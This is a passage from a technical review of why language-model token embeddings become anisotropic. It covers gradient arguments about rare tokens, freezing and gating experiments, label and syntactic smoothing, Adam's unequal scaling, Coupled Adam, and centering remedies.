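| Gemma-3-1B | 0.26 | 0.06 | 0.20 | 0.07 | 0.029 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.25 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.012 |
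| Qwen3-32B | 0.19 | 0.02 | 0.07 | 0.03 | 0.014 |

With an average cosine of 0.05, the mean embedding is roughly 0.22 times as long as a typical one. The embeddings of GPT-OSS-120B must therefore have a length of around 100, compared with about 1 for Llama-3.2-1B. The model stands out mostly for the scale of its embeddings.

Weight tying does not explain the long mean, because GPT-OSS-120B has separate input and output embedding matrices. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) gives 1.16 billion parameters for the input and output embeddings together, and one matrix with 201,088 tokens and 2,880 dimensions has only 0.58 billion. *Kronecker Embeddings* incorrectly lists the model as tied and suggests that tying contributed to the long mean.

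GPT-OSS-120B is still unusual in how widely its cosines vary. The fifth column of the table gives the standard deviation of the cosines, estimated from the two papers by subtracting the average cosine from Guha's figure and halving the result. For GPT-OSS-120B it is about 0.09, nearly five times what a round cloud of that width would give, shifted or not. Some pairs of tokens are therefore far more alike, or more opposed, than a common shift can explain, and centering would not remove this. The estimate assumes that both papers measured the same weights. The averages are rounded to two decimals, but the gap is too large for rounding to matter.

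Part of this extra spread is useful structure. Guha found groups of ten or more tokens around a common word, such as "cat", "Cat" and "cats". *Kronecker Embeddings* centered the embeddings of six models and found that about two thirds of a test word's five nearest neighbours were the same word with different capitals, spaces or punctuation. This count covers only the two word families in which tokenization did not distort the result.

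All these figures for large models describe input embeddings. In several models with separate input and output matrices, Guha found that a token's two embeddings are nearly perpendicular and that cosines are distributed differently in the two matrices. In tied models, which use one matrix for both, the distribution resembles that of the output embeddings. Low cosines among the input embeddings of DeepSeek or Qwen therefore do not rule out a shifted cloud in their output embeddings, which correspond more closely to the matrix that Gao and colleagues plotted.

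## Do gradients on rare tokens push embeddings together?

Gao and colleagues argue that rare tokens' embeddings end up in the same narrow region because nearly all of their updates push them away from hidden states. Later experiments on small models show that these updates do cause much of the anisotropy in a tied embedding matrix. Their proof is less convincing than these experiments because it relies on a condition that many current models may not meet. The updates also seem to shift rare tokens' embeddings as a group more than they make them similar to each other.

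### The gradient of one output embedding

Written out in terms of scores, the loss at one position is:

L = −e(t) · h + log Σ exp(e(j) · h), with the sum over all tokens j

Differentiating with respect to a single output embedding e(i) gives:

∂L/∂e(i) = (p(i) − y(i)) h, where y(i) is 1 for the correct token and 0 for every other token

Gradient descent subtracts this quantity, multiplied by a learning rate η:

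- correct token: e(t) becomes e(t) + η (1 − p(t)) h
- every other token: e(i) becomes e(i) − η p(i) h

In the earlier example with h = (2, 1), the model gave "is", "was" and "road" probabilities of 0.72, 0.27 and 0.01, and "is" was correct. A gradient step with a learning rate of 1 adds (0.56, 0.28) to the embedding of "is", and subtracts (0.53, 0.27) from that of "was" and (0.03, 0.01) from that of "road". All three changes lie along h, but the push on "was" is 20 times as strong as the push on "road" because its probability was 20 times as high.

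A rare token receives many pushes, but each one is weak. A newly initialised model gives every token a probability of about 1/N, so with 50,000 tokens, a million positions of text push each token away from the hidden states with a combined weight of about 20. A token that occurs once in that text receives one pull with a weight of about 1, so overall it moves away from the hidden states, while a token that occurs a thousand times receives pulls with a combined weight of about 1,000 and moves towards them. Once the model has learned that the rare token has a probability of about one in a million, its pushes also add up to about 1 and roughly balance the pull. Under plain gradient descent, most of the drift should therefore happen early, while the model still overestimates the probability of rare tokens.

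In a model with separate input and output embedding matrices, this gradient acts only on the output matrix. That fits Guha's finding that nearly all of the more anisotropic input matrices come from models with weight tying.

### Tokens that never appear

Gao and colleagues began with an extreme case, a token that is in the vocabulary but never appears in the training text. They held everything else in the model fixed. Over M positions, the loss then depends on the token's embedding e as follows:

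loss(e) = (1/M) Σ log(exp(e · h(m)) + C(m)), with the sum over positions m = 1, …, M

Here C(m) is a constant, the sum of exp(score) over all other tokens at position m. The loss falls whenever one of the scores e · h(m) falls. Gao and colleagues call a vector v a uniformly negative direction if v · h(m) is negative at every position. If such a direction exists, moving e further along it always lowers the loss, so the best embedding is infinitely long.

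Suppose the hidden states are (1, 0.2), (1, −0.3) and (0.8, 0.1). The direction (−1, 0) is uniformly negative because its dot products with them are −1, −1 and −0.8. If C, the sum of the other tokens' exponentiated logits, is 10 at each position, an embedding at the origin gives the absent token a probability of 0.09. At (−5, 0) its probability is below 0.002 everywhere, and at (−10, 0) it is below 0.00004. Moving the embedding farther in this direction always improves the predictions slightly, so no finite distance is optimal.

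A uniformly negative direction exists exactly when the convex hull of the hidden states does not contain the origin. The convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains all the points, which in this example is a triangle. The proof has two halves:

- If the hull contains the origin, some weighted average of the hidden states is zero, with no negative weights. The same weighted average of the dot products v · h(m) must then also be zero, which is impossible if they are all negative.
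- If the hull does not contain the origin, a plane through the origin can have the whole hull on one side. The direction perpendicular to this plane, pointing away from the hull, is uniformly negative.

Adding a fourth hidden state at (−1, 0) to the example puts the origin inside the convex hull. No direction then has a negative dot product with all four hidden states, so the absent token's best embedding has finite length.

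Gao and colleagues also proved that the uniformly negative directions form a convex set, and concluded that absent tokens probably end up in a convex cone. But this cone can be very wide. In the example with three hidden states, every direction between about 101 and 253 degrees is uniformly negative, a range of 152 degrees. This range widens as the hidden states cluster more tightly, so the theorem alone does not imply that embeddings crowd together.

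The embeddings crowd together because of how gradient descent moves them. It pushes all absent tokens along the same hidden states. Once the embeddings are far from the origin, the hidden state with the least negative score dominates the gradient. The embeddings then slowly turn towards the direction that makes the least negative score as negative as possible, about (−0.99, −0.12) in the example. Each push shrinks as the token's probability falls, so the token's score falls only with the logarithm of the number of steps. Training a thousand times longer lowers the score by about 7.

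### Fixed hidden states and layer normalization

The proof keeps all hidden states fixed while one embedding moves. In real training the hidden states change too, so a direction that has a negative dot product with all of them at one step may not at a later step. *Rare Words Degenerate All Words* (Yu, Song and colleagues, 2021) gives some evidence that the approximation is reasonable. It reports that the embeddings of rare tokens have negative dot products with almost all hidden states soon after they start to train.

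The condition that the convex hull of the hidden states excludes the origin is hard to meet when there are many hidden states. For random directions in 512 dimensions, the chance that the hull excludes the origin is one half with 1,024 vectors and less than one in a million with 1,200. A training run produces many millions of hidden states, so the condition can hold only if they are themselves anisotropic. This part of the argument therefore assumes some of what it is meant to explain.

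Gao and colleagues answered this with layer normalization. For each coordinate k, layer normalization produces h(k) = g(k) z(k) + b(k), where z is the standardized vector, g the learned scale and b the learned offset. The coordinates of z add up to zero. Dividing each coordinate of h by its scale and adding up the results gives the same number for every hidden state:

Σ h(k)/g(k) = Σ b(k)/g(k) = s

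All hidden states therefore lie on one flat surface, which does not pass through the origin unless s is exactly zero. Gao and colleagues argue that ordinary training would almost never make s exactly zero. They say they checked this empirically but give no figures.

The algebra is correct, but the direction it guarantees is unusual. If s is positive, the vector with coordinates −1/g(k) has a dot product of exactly −s with every hidden state, so moving an embedding along it lowers the token's score by the same amount at every position. A separate bias term for each token would have the same effect, so the drift can encode that a token is rare.

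The guarantee also doesn't establish how strong the effect is. For example, with 512 coordinates, scales of 1, and randomly signed offsets of about 0.1, the surface typically lies only about 0.1 from the origin. The hidden states are about 22.6 long, so each is within about 0.3 degrees of being perpendicular to the guaranteed direction. An absent token would drift mainly along other directions that the hidden states happen to share.

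The argument also depends on the learned offset b. Without it, s is zero, and the surface passes through the origin. RMSNorm normally has no offset, and because it does not subtract the mean, the coordinates need not add up to a fixed number. The hidden states of a model with RMSNorm may still share a direction, but the normalization does not guarantee it.

### From absent tokens to rare ones

Real vocabularies consist mostly of tokens that do appear, though seldom. In the translation data that Gao and colleagues used, more than 90% of tokens each make up less than a thousandth of the text. They split the loss for a token into sentences that do not contain it and a small share ε of sentences that do. They then bounded the distance between the best embedding for the first group of sentences alone, x*, and the best embedding overall, x*(ε):

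‖x* − x*(ε)‖² ≤ 4εB / (α − ε(α + β))

Here α is the smallest curvature of the loss on sentences without the token, B limits the size of the loss on sentences with it, and β limits how sharply that second loss can bend downwards. The bound holds if ε is less than α/(α + β). If two tokens are both rare, the set of sentences without one is almost the same as the set without the other, so their values of x* should be close, and so should their actual embeddings.

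The result depends on α. The loss for an absent token flattens out as its embedding moves away, so its curvature falls towards zero. A positive α must therefore come from a penalty on the length of the embeddings, such as weight decay. For example, if B is 10, β is 1, and the token appears in one sentence in 100,000, then with an α of 0.01 the embedding lies within 0.2 of x*. With an α of 0.0001, the bound is 2.1, which is longer than a typical BERT embedding, so it allows rare tokens to be almost anywhere. In the blog post *How word frequency affects language models*, Godey describes the same result as an effect that fades smoothly as frequency rises, and says it is probably not the only explanation for representation degeneration.

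### A shared direction at every step

The 2021 analysis that centered the embedding matrices of BERT, RoBERTa and GPT-2 gave a simpler version of this explanation that does not need a fixed direction. At each position, the gradient pushes the embeddings of all the incorrect tokens in the same direction, which changes with the hidden state from one position to the next. The analysis called this the common enemies effect. It affects all tokens, but rare ones most.

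For two incorrect tokens i and j, one update step changes the difference e(i) − e(j) by −η (p(i) − p(j)) h. If the model considers them equally likely, both embeddings shift by the same vector, which can raise their cosine similarity but leaves the distance between them unchanged. If one token is more probable, its embedding receives the stronger push, which narrows the gap between the two embeddings only along h.

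Such pushes would move the embedding cloud away from the origin, as the centering results suggest has happened. The pull on the correct token cancels these pushes when averaged over the whole vocabulary, but rare tokens can still drift. The rival explanation based on Adam starts from this cancellation.

BERT's vocabulary allows a fairly direct test because 994 unused entries were never inputs or correct answers during training. Their embeddings received only pushes from the prediction loss. If pushes dominate the training of rare tokens, the embeddings of those tokens should point in roughly the same direction as those of the unused entries. The 2021 analysis found an average cosine of 0.63 between the unused entries and the mostly rare tokens at positions 28,500 to 29,500 in the vocabulary. The average was 0.27 for tokens at positions 2,000 to 3,000, which include very frequent ones such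 as "to". The average cosine rose quickly from the most frequent tokens to the rest. RoBERTa showed a similar pattern when the last 1,000 vocabulary entries were used in place of unused ones.

This is good evidence that rare tokens end up where pushes alone would take them. However, it shows only where the embeddings end up, not how they got there, and a token's position in the vocabulary is only a rough guide to its frequency. BERT also does not need the shift to record rarity, because it has a separate bias term for each token that could do so.

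Godey compared each token's position along the singular directions of BERT's embedding matrix with the token's frequency. The directions with the largest singular values had the highest correlations, up to about 0.25. That accounts for only about 6% of the variation along a direction, although a linear correlation may understate the relationship because token frequencies are so skewed.

### Freezing the rare tokens

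Yu and colleagues tested the account by keeping the embeddings of rare tokens, those with a relative frequency below roughly one in a million, at their initial random values during training. They used the same translation task and type of transformer as Gao and colleagues. The average cosine over all pairs of embeddings fell from 0.528 to 0.023. BLEU, a score for how closely translations match human ones, rose from 27.3 to 28.0.

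Part of the fall in the average cosine is automatic, because embeddings frozen at their random initial values have a cosine of about 0 with everything and lower the average even if the others don't change. This effect could explain the whole fall only if Yu and colleagues had frozen about four fifths of the vocabulary. A second run, in which they froze the rare tokens' embeddings for the first 8,000 steps and then trained them, gives cleaner evidence. The average dot product within the common group and within the moderately frequent group rose steeply after the rare tokens began training.

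Yu and colleagues concluded that rare tokens cause the embeddings of other tokens to degenerate too. This may happen through the hidden states. The gradient moves a hidden state towards the embedding of the correct token and away from the average embedding of the tokens to which the model assigned high probability. If rare token embeddings gather on one side of the origin, hidden states may shift towards the other side. Frequent token embeddings move towards the hidden states, so they would then come to share a direction as well.

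The published version of the paper, *Rare Tokens Degenerate All Tokens* (2022), repeated the freezing experiment on a 42-million-parameter language model trained on WikiText-103, a dataset of about 100 million words from Wikipedia. Freezing raised the partition-function isotropy I(W) from 0.293 to 0.739. Total perplexity barely changed, but perplexity on rare tokens rose from 814 to 3,018.

The higher perplexity is unsurprising, since a model can hardly learn to predict a token whose output embedding is frozen. The loss rises by about 1.3 per rare token. If rare tokens made up a thousandth of the text, this would raise total perplexity by only 0.13%, so the total would barely show the increase. I(W) also rises when embeddings are shorter, and frozen embeddings keep their initial length, so some of the improvement may reflect length. The average cosine in the translation experiment does not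 depend on length.

### Which pushes are responsible

Freezing removes pulls and pushes alike. To find out which updates matter, Yu and colleagues split the gradient for a rare token r into three sums:

- the pull: −Σ (1 − p(r|h)) h, over positions where r is correct
- pushes from common tokens: Σ p(r|h) h, over positions where a common token is correct
- pushes from other rare tokens: Σ p(r|h) h, over positions where a different rare token is correct

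They blame the pushes from common tokens, which all rare tokens receive at the same positions and in the same direction. The pushes from other rare tokens are more useful because they help keep rare tokens apart.

Their method, adaptive gradient gating, multiplies each sum of pushes by a factor between 0 and 1 and leaves the pull unchanged. For pushes from other rare tokens, the factor is the token's count divided by the average count in the rare group, capped at 1, so it weakens these pushes only for tokens with below-average counts. The method updates its list of rare tokens throughout training. It does not change the gradients of the hidden states.

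Yu and colleagues trained a 24-layer GPT-2 model with 358 million parameters from scratch on WikiText-103. The table compares ordinary training with the full method and with versions that lack one part of it.

| Training | Total perplexity | Distinct tokens predicted | I(W) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 15.51 | 13,143 | 0.377 |
| Full gating | 15.51 | 13,737 | 0.813 |
| Pushes from common tokens not reduced | 15.48 | 13,018 | 0.367 |
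| Pushes from other rare tokens not reduced | 15.51 | 13,682 | 0.701 |
| List of rare tokens fixed after one pass through the data | 15.55 | 13,614 | 0.752 |

The third row supports their diagnosis. When the pushes from common tokens keep their full strength, I(W) is no better than in ordinary training. Reducing only those pushes produces about three quarters of the improvement. The method changes only the updates for rare tokens, but the other frequency groups also became more isotropic. I(W) rose from 0.51 to 0.70 for frequent tokens, from 0.33 to 0.71 for moderately frequent ones and from 0.28 to 0.81 for rare ones.

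Gating also cut the perplexity on rare tokens from 439 to 75, whereas freezing had made it much worse. Both interventions raised I(W) above 0.7, so a more isotropic matrix does not by itself make rare tokens easier to predict. Gating probably did better because it keeps the pull, which freezing removes.

Some of this improvement may come from overestimating rare tokens. If the pushes on a token are multiplied by a factor g below 1, they balance the pull only when the model predicts the token about 1/g times as often as it occurs. Giving every rare token six times its previous probability would lower their perplexity from 439 to about 73, and would hardly change total perplexity if rare tokens are a very small share of the text. The gated model predicted more distinct rare tokens than the human text contains. Yu and colleagues also found that treating too many tokens as rare increased variety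 but worsened isotropy and perplexity, which they describe as the generation of improper tokens.

Other results suggest that the embeddings themselves improved. The nearest neighbours of "homepage" included "BOX" and "hashes" in the ordinary model, but "website" and "webpage" with gating. Those of "policymakers" included "Steam" and "death" in the ordinary model, but "politicians" and "activists" with gating. The rank correlation between the model's cosines and human similarity ratings rose on all four collections of ratings, from a range of 0.32 to 0.48 without gating to a range of 0.36 to 0.65 with it. The smallest gain, from 0.32 to 0.36, was on the rare-word collection. Centering the ordinary model's embeddings might achieve some of the same gain, since a smaller common component also makes cosines more informative.

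### Giving rare tokens more pulls

Diehl Martinez, Goriely and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Frequency Bias and Anisotropy in Language Model Pre-Training with Syntactic Smoothing*, approached the problem from the other side. They left the pushes in place and gave rare tokens more pulls. Normally, the training target assigns 1 to the correct token and 0 to all others. Syntactic smoothing assigns 1 − α to the correct token j and shares α among the others:

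q(i) = α · s(i, j) / Σ s(k, j)

The similarity s(i, j) depends on how often each token occurs as each of 12 parts of speech, such as noun or verb. A rare verb therefore receives part of the target probability whenever a common verb is correct. The gradient for its output embedding becomes (p(i) − q(i)) h, so gradient descent moves the embedding in the direction of h whenever the target probability q(i) is larger than the predicted probability p(i).

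They compared this with ordinary label smoothing, which divides α equally among all tokens. Label smoothing already removes the extreme case in Gao and colleagues' argument, because it gives an absent token a small target probability at every position. Driving that token's probability towards zero therefore no longer lowers the loss.

The test model was a small version of RoBERTa with 8 layers and a vocabulary of 8,192 tokens, trained on about 10 million tokens of text, more than half of it transcribed speech. Anisotropy is the average cosine similarity between hidden states, computed from 1,000 pairs per layer, averaged over the layers and given as a percentage. Frequency bias is measured with a grammar test in which the model should prefer the correct sentence of a pair, such as "Grace's piano teachers are known" over "Grace's piano teachers are replied". The bias is the model's accuracy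 on pairs where the correct sentence has the more frequent words, minus its accuracy on pairs where the correct sentence has the rarer ones. In the table, a falling α decreases to zero during training.

| Training | Frequency bias | Anisotropy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.8 | 51.3 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.2 | 5.5 | 40.2 |
| Label smoothing, α = 0.5 | 2.7 | 40.3 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.2 | 2.9 | 39.7 |
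| Syntactic smoothing, α = 0.5 | −0.2 | 33.8 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α falling from 0.2 | 7.4 | 39.9 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α falling from 0.5 | 5.7 | 34.5 |
| Syntactic smoothing, α falling from 0.8 | 5.2 | 31.0 |

Every form of smoothing reduced both frequency bias and anisotropy, as the frequency account predicts. Using a different measure of grammatical similarity gave similar reductions in anisotropy, to between 34.5 and 39.1. Diehl Martinez and colleagues also report a correlation of 0.73 between bias and anisotropy, using measurements from the second half of each training run. But these include repeated measurements of the same few models, and there is little sign among the finished models that one quantity closely follows the other. The correlation across the eight finished models in the table is about 0.60, and it falls to 0.16 without the ordinary model. The model with the lowest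 anisotropy still had a bias of 5.2.

The experiment also tests the gradient account only indirectly, because it measured hidden states and the account concerns output embeddings. The gradient on a hidden state is Σ p(j) e(j) − e(t). Adding the same vector to every output embedding leaves this gradient unchanged, because the probabilities add up to 1. Shifting all the output embeddings together therefore cannot make hidden states anisotropic through the output layer. Smoothing must have changed the hidden states in some other way, perhaps through the differences between frequent and rare embeddings or, if the matrix is tied, through the vectors that enter the first layer.

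The strongest evidence therefore comes from the freezing and gating experiments, which show that updates to rare tokens cause a large part of the anisotropy in the embedding matrices of models with up to 358 million parameters. Yu and colleagues ran each experiment once, so small differences between versions may be due to chance, but a rise in I(W) from 0.377 to 0.813 probably is not. They trained all of their models with Adam, so the experiments cannot show whether the same gradients would move the embeddings as far under an optimizer that does not rescale each token's updates.

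## Does the Adam optimizer cause the shift?

In tied embedding matrices, Adam causes most of the common shift, at least in models of up to 2.6 billion parameters. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk tested this by changing only how the optimizer scales its updates to the embeddings. The length of the mean embedding was 40% to 82% of the average embedding length with standard Adam, and 1% to 14% with their modified version. They explain why Adam's updates fail to cancel at a single step, but a lasting drift needs further conditions.

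### Why plain gradient descent leaves the mean in place

At each position in the training text, the gradient on the output embedding e(i) is (p(i) − y(i)) h. Adding this up over the whole vocabulary gives:

Σ (p(i) − y(i)) h = (1 − 1) h = 0

The probabilities add up to 1, and y(i) is 1 for exactly one token, so the pull on the correct token balances the combined push on the others and the gradients sum to zero. Plain gradient descent multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, so the mean embedding stays where it was at the start of training. Momentum replaces each gradient with a running average of recent gradients. These averages also sum to zero, so momentum doesn't move the mean either.

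Individual embeddings can still move a long way. If thousands of rare tokens drift away from the hidden states, frequent tokens must move towards the hidden states by the same total amount.

### How Adam breaks the balance

For every coordinate of every embedding, Adam keeps a running average m of the gradient and a running average v of its square, called the second moment. Apart from a correction early in training, the update is:

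e(i) becomes e(i) − η m(i) / (√v(i) + ε)

Here ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division gives larger steps to parameters with small gradients, which helps the model learn rare words. The averages m(i) still add up to zero over the vocabulary, but Adam divides each one by a different number, so the updates generally do not add up to zero.

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk found that the second moment is roughly proportional to a token's frequency f(i). They split the expected squared gradient into positions where the token is correct and positions where it is not:

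E[g(i)²] ∝ f(i) · E[(1 − p(i))² if correct] + (1 − f(i)) · E[p(i)² if incorrect]

They then estimated both expectations at ten checkpoints of each of three models. The first expectation hardly depended on frequency and the second rose in proportion to it, so the whole sum is proportional to frequency. When they measured v directly, a linear fit against frequency explained 85% of the variation on average. A few very frequent tokens dominate this fit, so it is weaker evidence about rare tokens. If v is proportional to frequency throughout the range, then when one token is 10,000 times rarer than another, Adam multiplies its gradient by a factor 100 times as large.

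Suppose a vocabulary has three tokens with frequencies of 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01. The model predicts them with probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the first token is correct. The table gives each update as a multiple of the hidden state h, leaving out the learning rate and other shared factors.

| Token | Frequency | Plain update | Divided by the root of the frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| First (correct) | 0.90 | +0.3 | +0.32 |
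| Second | 0.09 | −0.2 | −0.67 |
| Third | 0.01 | −0.1 | −1.00 |
| Sum | | 0 | −1.35 |

The plain updates cancel out. After the division, the rarest token gets the largest of the three updates, and the mean embedding moves away from h by 1.35/3 = 0.45.

### What turns single steps into a drift

A later step can undo this one. If the third token is correct and the predictions are the same, its scaled update is +9.0 and the sum is +7.6. The third token is correct at only one in a hundred positions, so the sum still averages −1.06 and the mean keeps moving away from h. The average is negative only because the model overestimates the two rarer tokens. If its probabilities matched the frequencies, the three possible sums would be −0.29, +1.98 and +8.65, and their average, weighted by 0.90, 0.09 and 0.01, would be zero. With fixed scaling factors, the drift should fade as the model learns how rare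 each token is.

Adam's scaling factors are not fixed, however. Kar (2026), in *Why Adaptive Optimizers Underestimate Rare Tokens*, derived an exact expression for the change in each coordinate of the mean embedding at one step:

change = −η · Cov(s(i), m(i)), with the covariance over all tokens i

Adam multiplies m(i) by a factor s(i), which is essentially 1/√v(i). The mean moves away from the hidden states whenever the tokens being pushed have larger factors than the tokens being pulled. The timing of a rare token's updates tends to produce this pattern. When the token appears, its second moment v(i) jumps, which shrinks the pull. The second moment then decays until the token's next appearance, which enlarges the later pushes.

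For example, if a token appears once every 100 updates and the model predicts it at exactly that rate, its 99 pushes balance its single pull under plain gradient descent. With a common Adam setting (β₂ = 0.95), v is an average over roughly the last 20 updates. Kar's formula for RMSProp, which is Adam without momentum, then divides the last push before the token's next appearance by a number about 11 times smaller than the one it uses for the pull. Together, the 99 pushes outweigh the pull by more than four to one. Adding momentum changed this result little in a simulation. A model can therefore keep drifting even after it has learned the right frequencies.

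Drift also requires the hidden states to share a direction. Each step moves the mean along the current h, so the steps would largely cancel across positions if the hidden states pointed evenly in all directions. Like the argument by Gao and colleagues, this one assumes some anisotropy in the hidden states.

Lastly, the shift in the mean may persist. In an untied model, the loss does not depend on a shift shared by all output embeddings, so only weight decay or another added term can reverse it.

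Tokens that never appear as the correct one meet these conditions most easily. Their gradients are tiny but nearly always point the same way along the shared direction, so m and √v shrink together and their ratio stays close to 1. The size of the gradient then matters little. *A Deafening Silence* (2026), which studies how models forget during fine-tuning, found that the distances parameters moved over 120 steps were within a factor of ten of each other, although their gradients differed greatly in size. In a small language model that Kar trained, tokens that never occurred ended with an average log-probability of −27.4 under Adam and −13.5 under gradient descent with momentum, which does not enlarge small gradients.

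Adam thus amplifies the pushes on rare tokens that Yu and colleagues identified. Their gating method worked despite Adam because it reduced the pushes without changing the pull. Reducing a rare token's whole gradient by a constant factor would have had almost no effect, because Adam divides that factor out.

### Coupled Adam

Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk restored the balance with Coupled Adam, which replaces each embedding's second moment with the average over the vocabulary, separately for each coordinate. All tokens share the same scaling factor as a result. In the three-token example, the average frequency is 1/3, its square root is 0.58, and the updates become +0.52, −0.35 and −0.17, which add up to zero again. The rest of the model still uses standard Adam.

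They trained models of 125, 355 and 760 million parameters on web text, with three runs per setting, and models of 1.3 and 2.6 billion parameters with one run each. Each cell in the table gives the result for standard Adam, then for Coupled Adam. The relative mean is the length of the mean embedding divided by the average length of the embeddings. Word similarity is the correlation between cosines and human ratings, averaged over four collections of word pairs.

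| Parameters | Training tokens | I(W) | Relative mean | Word similarity | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 5 billion | 0.31 / 0.94 | 0.67 / 0.01 | 0.15 / 0.55 | 3.14 / 3.12 |
| 125 million | 10 billion | 0.21 / 0.91 | 0.75 / 0.02 | 0.09 / 0.57 | 3.07 / 3.03 |
| 125 million | 20 billion | 0.10 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.03 | 0.05 / 0.57 | 3.03 / 2.97 |
| 760 million | 20 billion | 0.28 / 0.94 | 0.73 / 0.01 | 0.03 / 0.58 | 2.68 / 2.65 |
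| 1.3 billion | 26 billion | 0.50 / 0.96 | 0.45 / 0.03 | 0.53 / 0.66 | 2.433 / 2.448 |
| 1.3 billion | 105 billion | 0.40 / 0.82 | 0.43 / 0.09 | 0.52 / 0.67 | 2.278 / 2.277 |
| 2.6 billion | 52 billion | 0.51 / 0.86 | 0.40 / 0.06 | 0.55 / 0.66 | 2.257 / 2.273 |
| 2.6 billion | 210 billion | 0.34 / 0.65 | 0.41 / 0.14 | 0.54 / 0.67 | 2.131 / 2.129 |

Coupled Adam has a large effect on the geometry in every row, and it also changes which embeddings are long. In the 125-million-parameter model trained on 20 billion tokens, the correlation between an embedding's length and its token's frequency was −0.66 with standard Adam and +0.77 with Coupled Adam. This fits the idea that standard Adam moves the embeddings of rare tokens far from the origin.

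Under standard Adam, I(W) falls as the amount of training data grows. In the smallest model, it falls from 0.31 to 0.21 and then to 0.10, and the relative mean rises, so the embeddings do become more one-sided. In the two largest models, I(W) also falls, but the relative mean hardly changes. The mean grows longer in these models because all the embeddings do, and I(W) depends on length.

Another experiment shows that I(W) can be misleading. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk divided the shared second moment by 32, which made the steps about 5.7 times as large. I(W) dropped from 0.83 to 0.01, which would suggest extreme anisotropy. But the relative mean was only 0.06, word similarity stayed at 0.57, and the loss rose by 0.01.

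Coupled Adam improved prediction much less than it improved geometry. For the smallest model, it lowered the loss by 0.02 with 5 billion tokens and by 0.06 with 20 billion. Average accuracy on a set of standard language tasks did not improve significantly in any model trained on 5 billion tokens, and with 20 billion it rose by less than one percentage point. The two largest models did slightly worse with Coupled Adam on the smaller datasets and about equally well on the larger ones. With a single run each, differences of 0.002 in the loss could easily be due to chance. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk attribute the weaker results to larger batches, which leave fewer update steps for the same amount of data.

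### What the experiment leaves open

The theory covers only the gradient from the output layer, but all of these models use weight tying, so their embeddings also receive gradients from the input side, which need not add up to zero. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk suspect that this explains the shift that remains under Coupled Adam, but they did not train untied models to check. In the largest run, the remaining shift reached 14% of the average embedding length. They also applied no weight decay to the embeddings, so the shift may be smaller in models trained with it.

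It is also unclear why Coupled Adam lowers the loss, since removing a common shift cannot do so in an untied model. Kar points to another consequence of Adam's scaling, an error in predicted probabilities. When the pushes on a token outweigh the pull, its predicted probability falls until the two balance. For the token that appears once every 100 updates, they balance when the predicted probability is about a fifth of the token's true frequency. Centering does not correct this error, because the error changes the token's score relative to the others and centering leaves relative scores unchanged.

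Kar's small language model separates the two effects. It has an untied output layer and learns from artificial text whose true probabilities are known.

| Optimizer | Mean score over the vocabulary | Test loss |
|---|---|---|
| Adam | −46.8 | 3.603 |
| AMSGrad | −5.3 | 3.500 |
| Coupled Adam | 0.0 | 3.499 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 0.0 | 3.467 |

AMSGrad is a variant of Adam that uses the largest second moment so far, so a token's scaling factor no longer grows between appearances. It still shifts the mean embedding, but its loss is practically the same as Coupled Adam's. Removing the shift therefore doesn't explain the improvement over Adam in this model.

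The underestimation of rare tokens probably explains little of the gain in the larger models. With β₂ = 0.95 and the batches of about 100,000 tokens that Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk used for their smaller models, the underestimation is substantial only for tokens rarer than about one in two million. Such tokens could make up at most 2.5% of the text, even if they included all 50,000 vocabulary entries, so their average loss would have to fall by at least 2.4 to lower the total loss by 0.06. Because these models tie their weights, the shift also changes the vectors that enter the first layer, and removing it there may have helped.

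### Other optimizers

If unequal scaling causes the shift, any optimizer that keeps the updates balanced should prevent it. Stollenwerk and Stollenwerk trained the embeddings of their smallest model by gradient descent with momentum, using a learning rate several hundred times higher to make up for the absence of Adam's division. With 20 billion tokens, I(W) was 0.98 and the relative mean was 0.02. The loss was 3.00, between standard Adam (3.03) and Coupled Adam (2.97). With 5 billion tokens, the loss was 3.17, slightly worse than standard Adam's 3.14, so a well-centered matrix does not guarantee better predictions.

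Kar extended the comparison to twelve optimizers on a simple classifier with 512 classes, a quarter of which never occurred. Gradient descent, two forms of momentum, Shampoo, Muon and Coupled Adam kept the mean output vector fixed to within rounding error. The other six, which included Adam, RMSProp, Adafactor and Lion, moved it by 0.36 to 1.4. These sizes depend on the learning rates, so they do not rank the optimizers, but each optimizer fell into the group the theory predicts.

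Muon is the most relevant of these for current models. It evens out the singular values of the whole momentum matrix instead of scaling each coordinate, so a sum of zero over the vocabulary stays zero. But Muon users normally apply it only to the hidden layers, which does not prevent the shift because they still train the embeddings and output layer with AdamW, a version of Adam with a separate weight decay step.

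*MuonIO* (2026) proposes a Muon-style update for the output layer too, and reports a lower loss. It normalizes each token's row separately, so the updates should again fail to cancel. In the three-token example, they would become +1, −1 and −1 times the direction of h, which add up to −1 times that direction. As the paper acknowledges, its analysis does not account for the fact that a common shift leaves the softmax unchanged.

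### Centering during training

A more direct remedy is to let Adam shift the mean and then remove the shift. Stollenwerk and colleagues tried this in two ways. μ-centering subtracts the mean output embedding, μ, from every output embedding after each update, while μ-loss adds a small penalty proportional to the squared length of μ. They wanted to keep the scores from growing very large late in training and the loss from shooting up. The average score over the vocabulary is μ · h, where h is the hidden state, so a long mean embedding that lines up with the hidden states makes all the scores large together.

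They trained models of 16 to 221 million parameters at seven learning rates, some far higher than normal, to provoke the failure. For each method, they measured how far the loss exceeded its best value, averaged across the learning rates. In the largest untied model, this excess was 0.41 with no remedy, 0.11 with z-loss (a common penalty on the logarithm of the softmax denominator), 0.07 with soft-capping (which squeezes all scores into a fixed range), and 0.06 with either form of centering. Tied models gave similar results. Centering added less than 1% to the training time.

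Centering can have this benefit even though it changes no probabilities in exact arithmetic, because models usually train in bfloat16, a number format with about two to three significant digits. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with eleven tokens, one scoring 128.5 and the other ten scoring 128. The first should have a probability of 0.142. But bfloat16 numbers between 128 and 256 are spaced 1 apart, so 128.5 can be rounded to 128, which lowers the probability to 0.091. Subtracting 128 from every score would give 0.5 and 0, which bfloat16 stores exactly.

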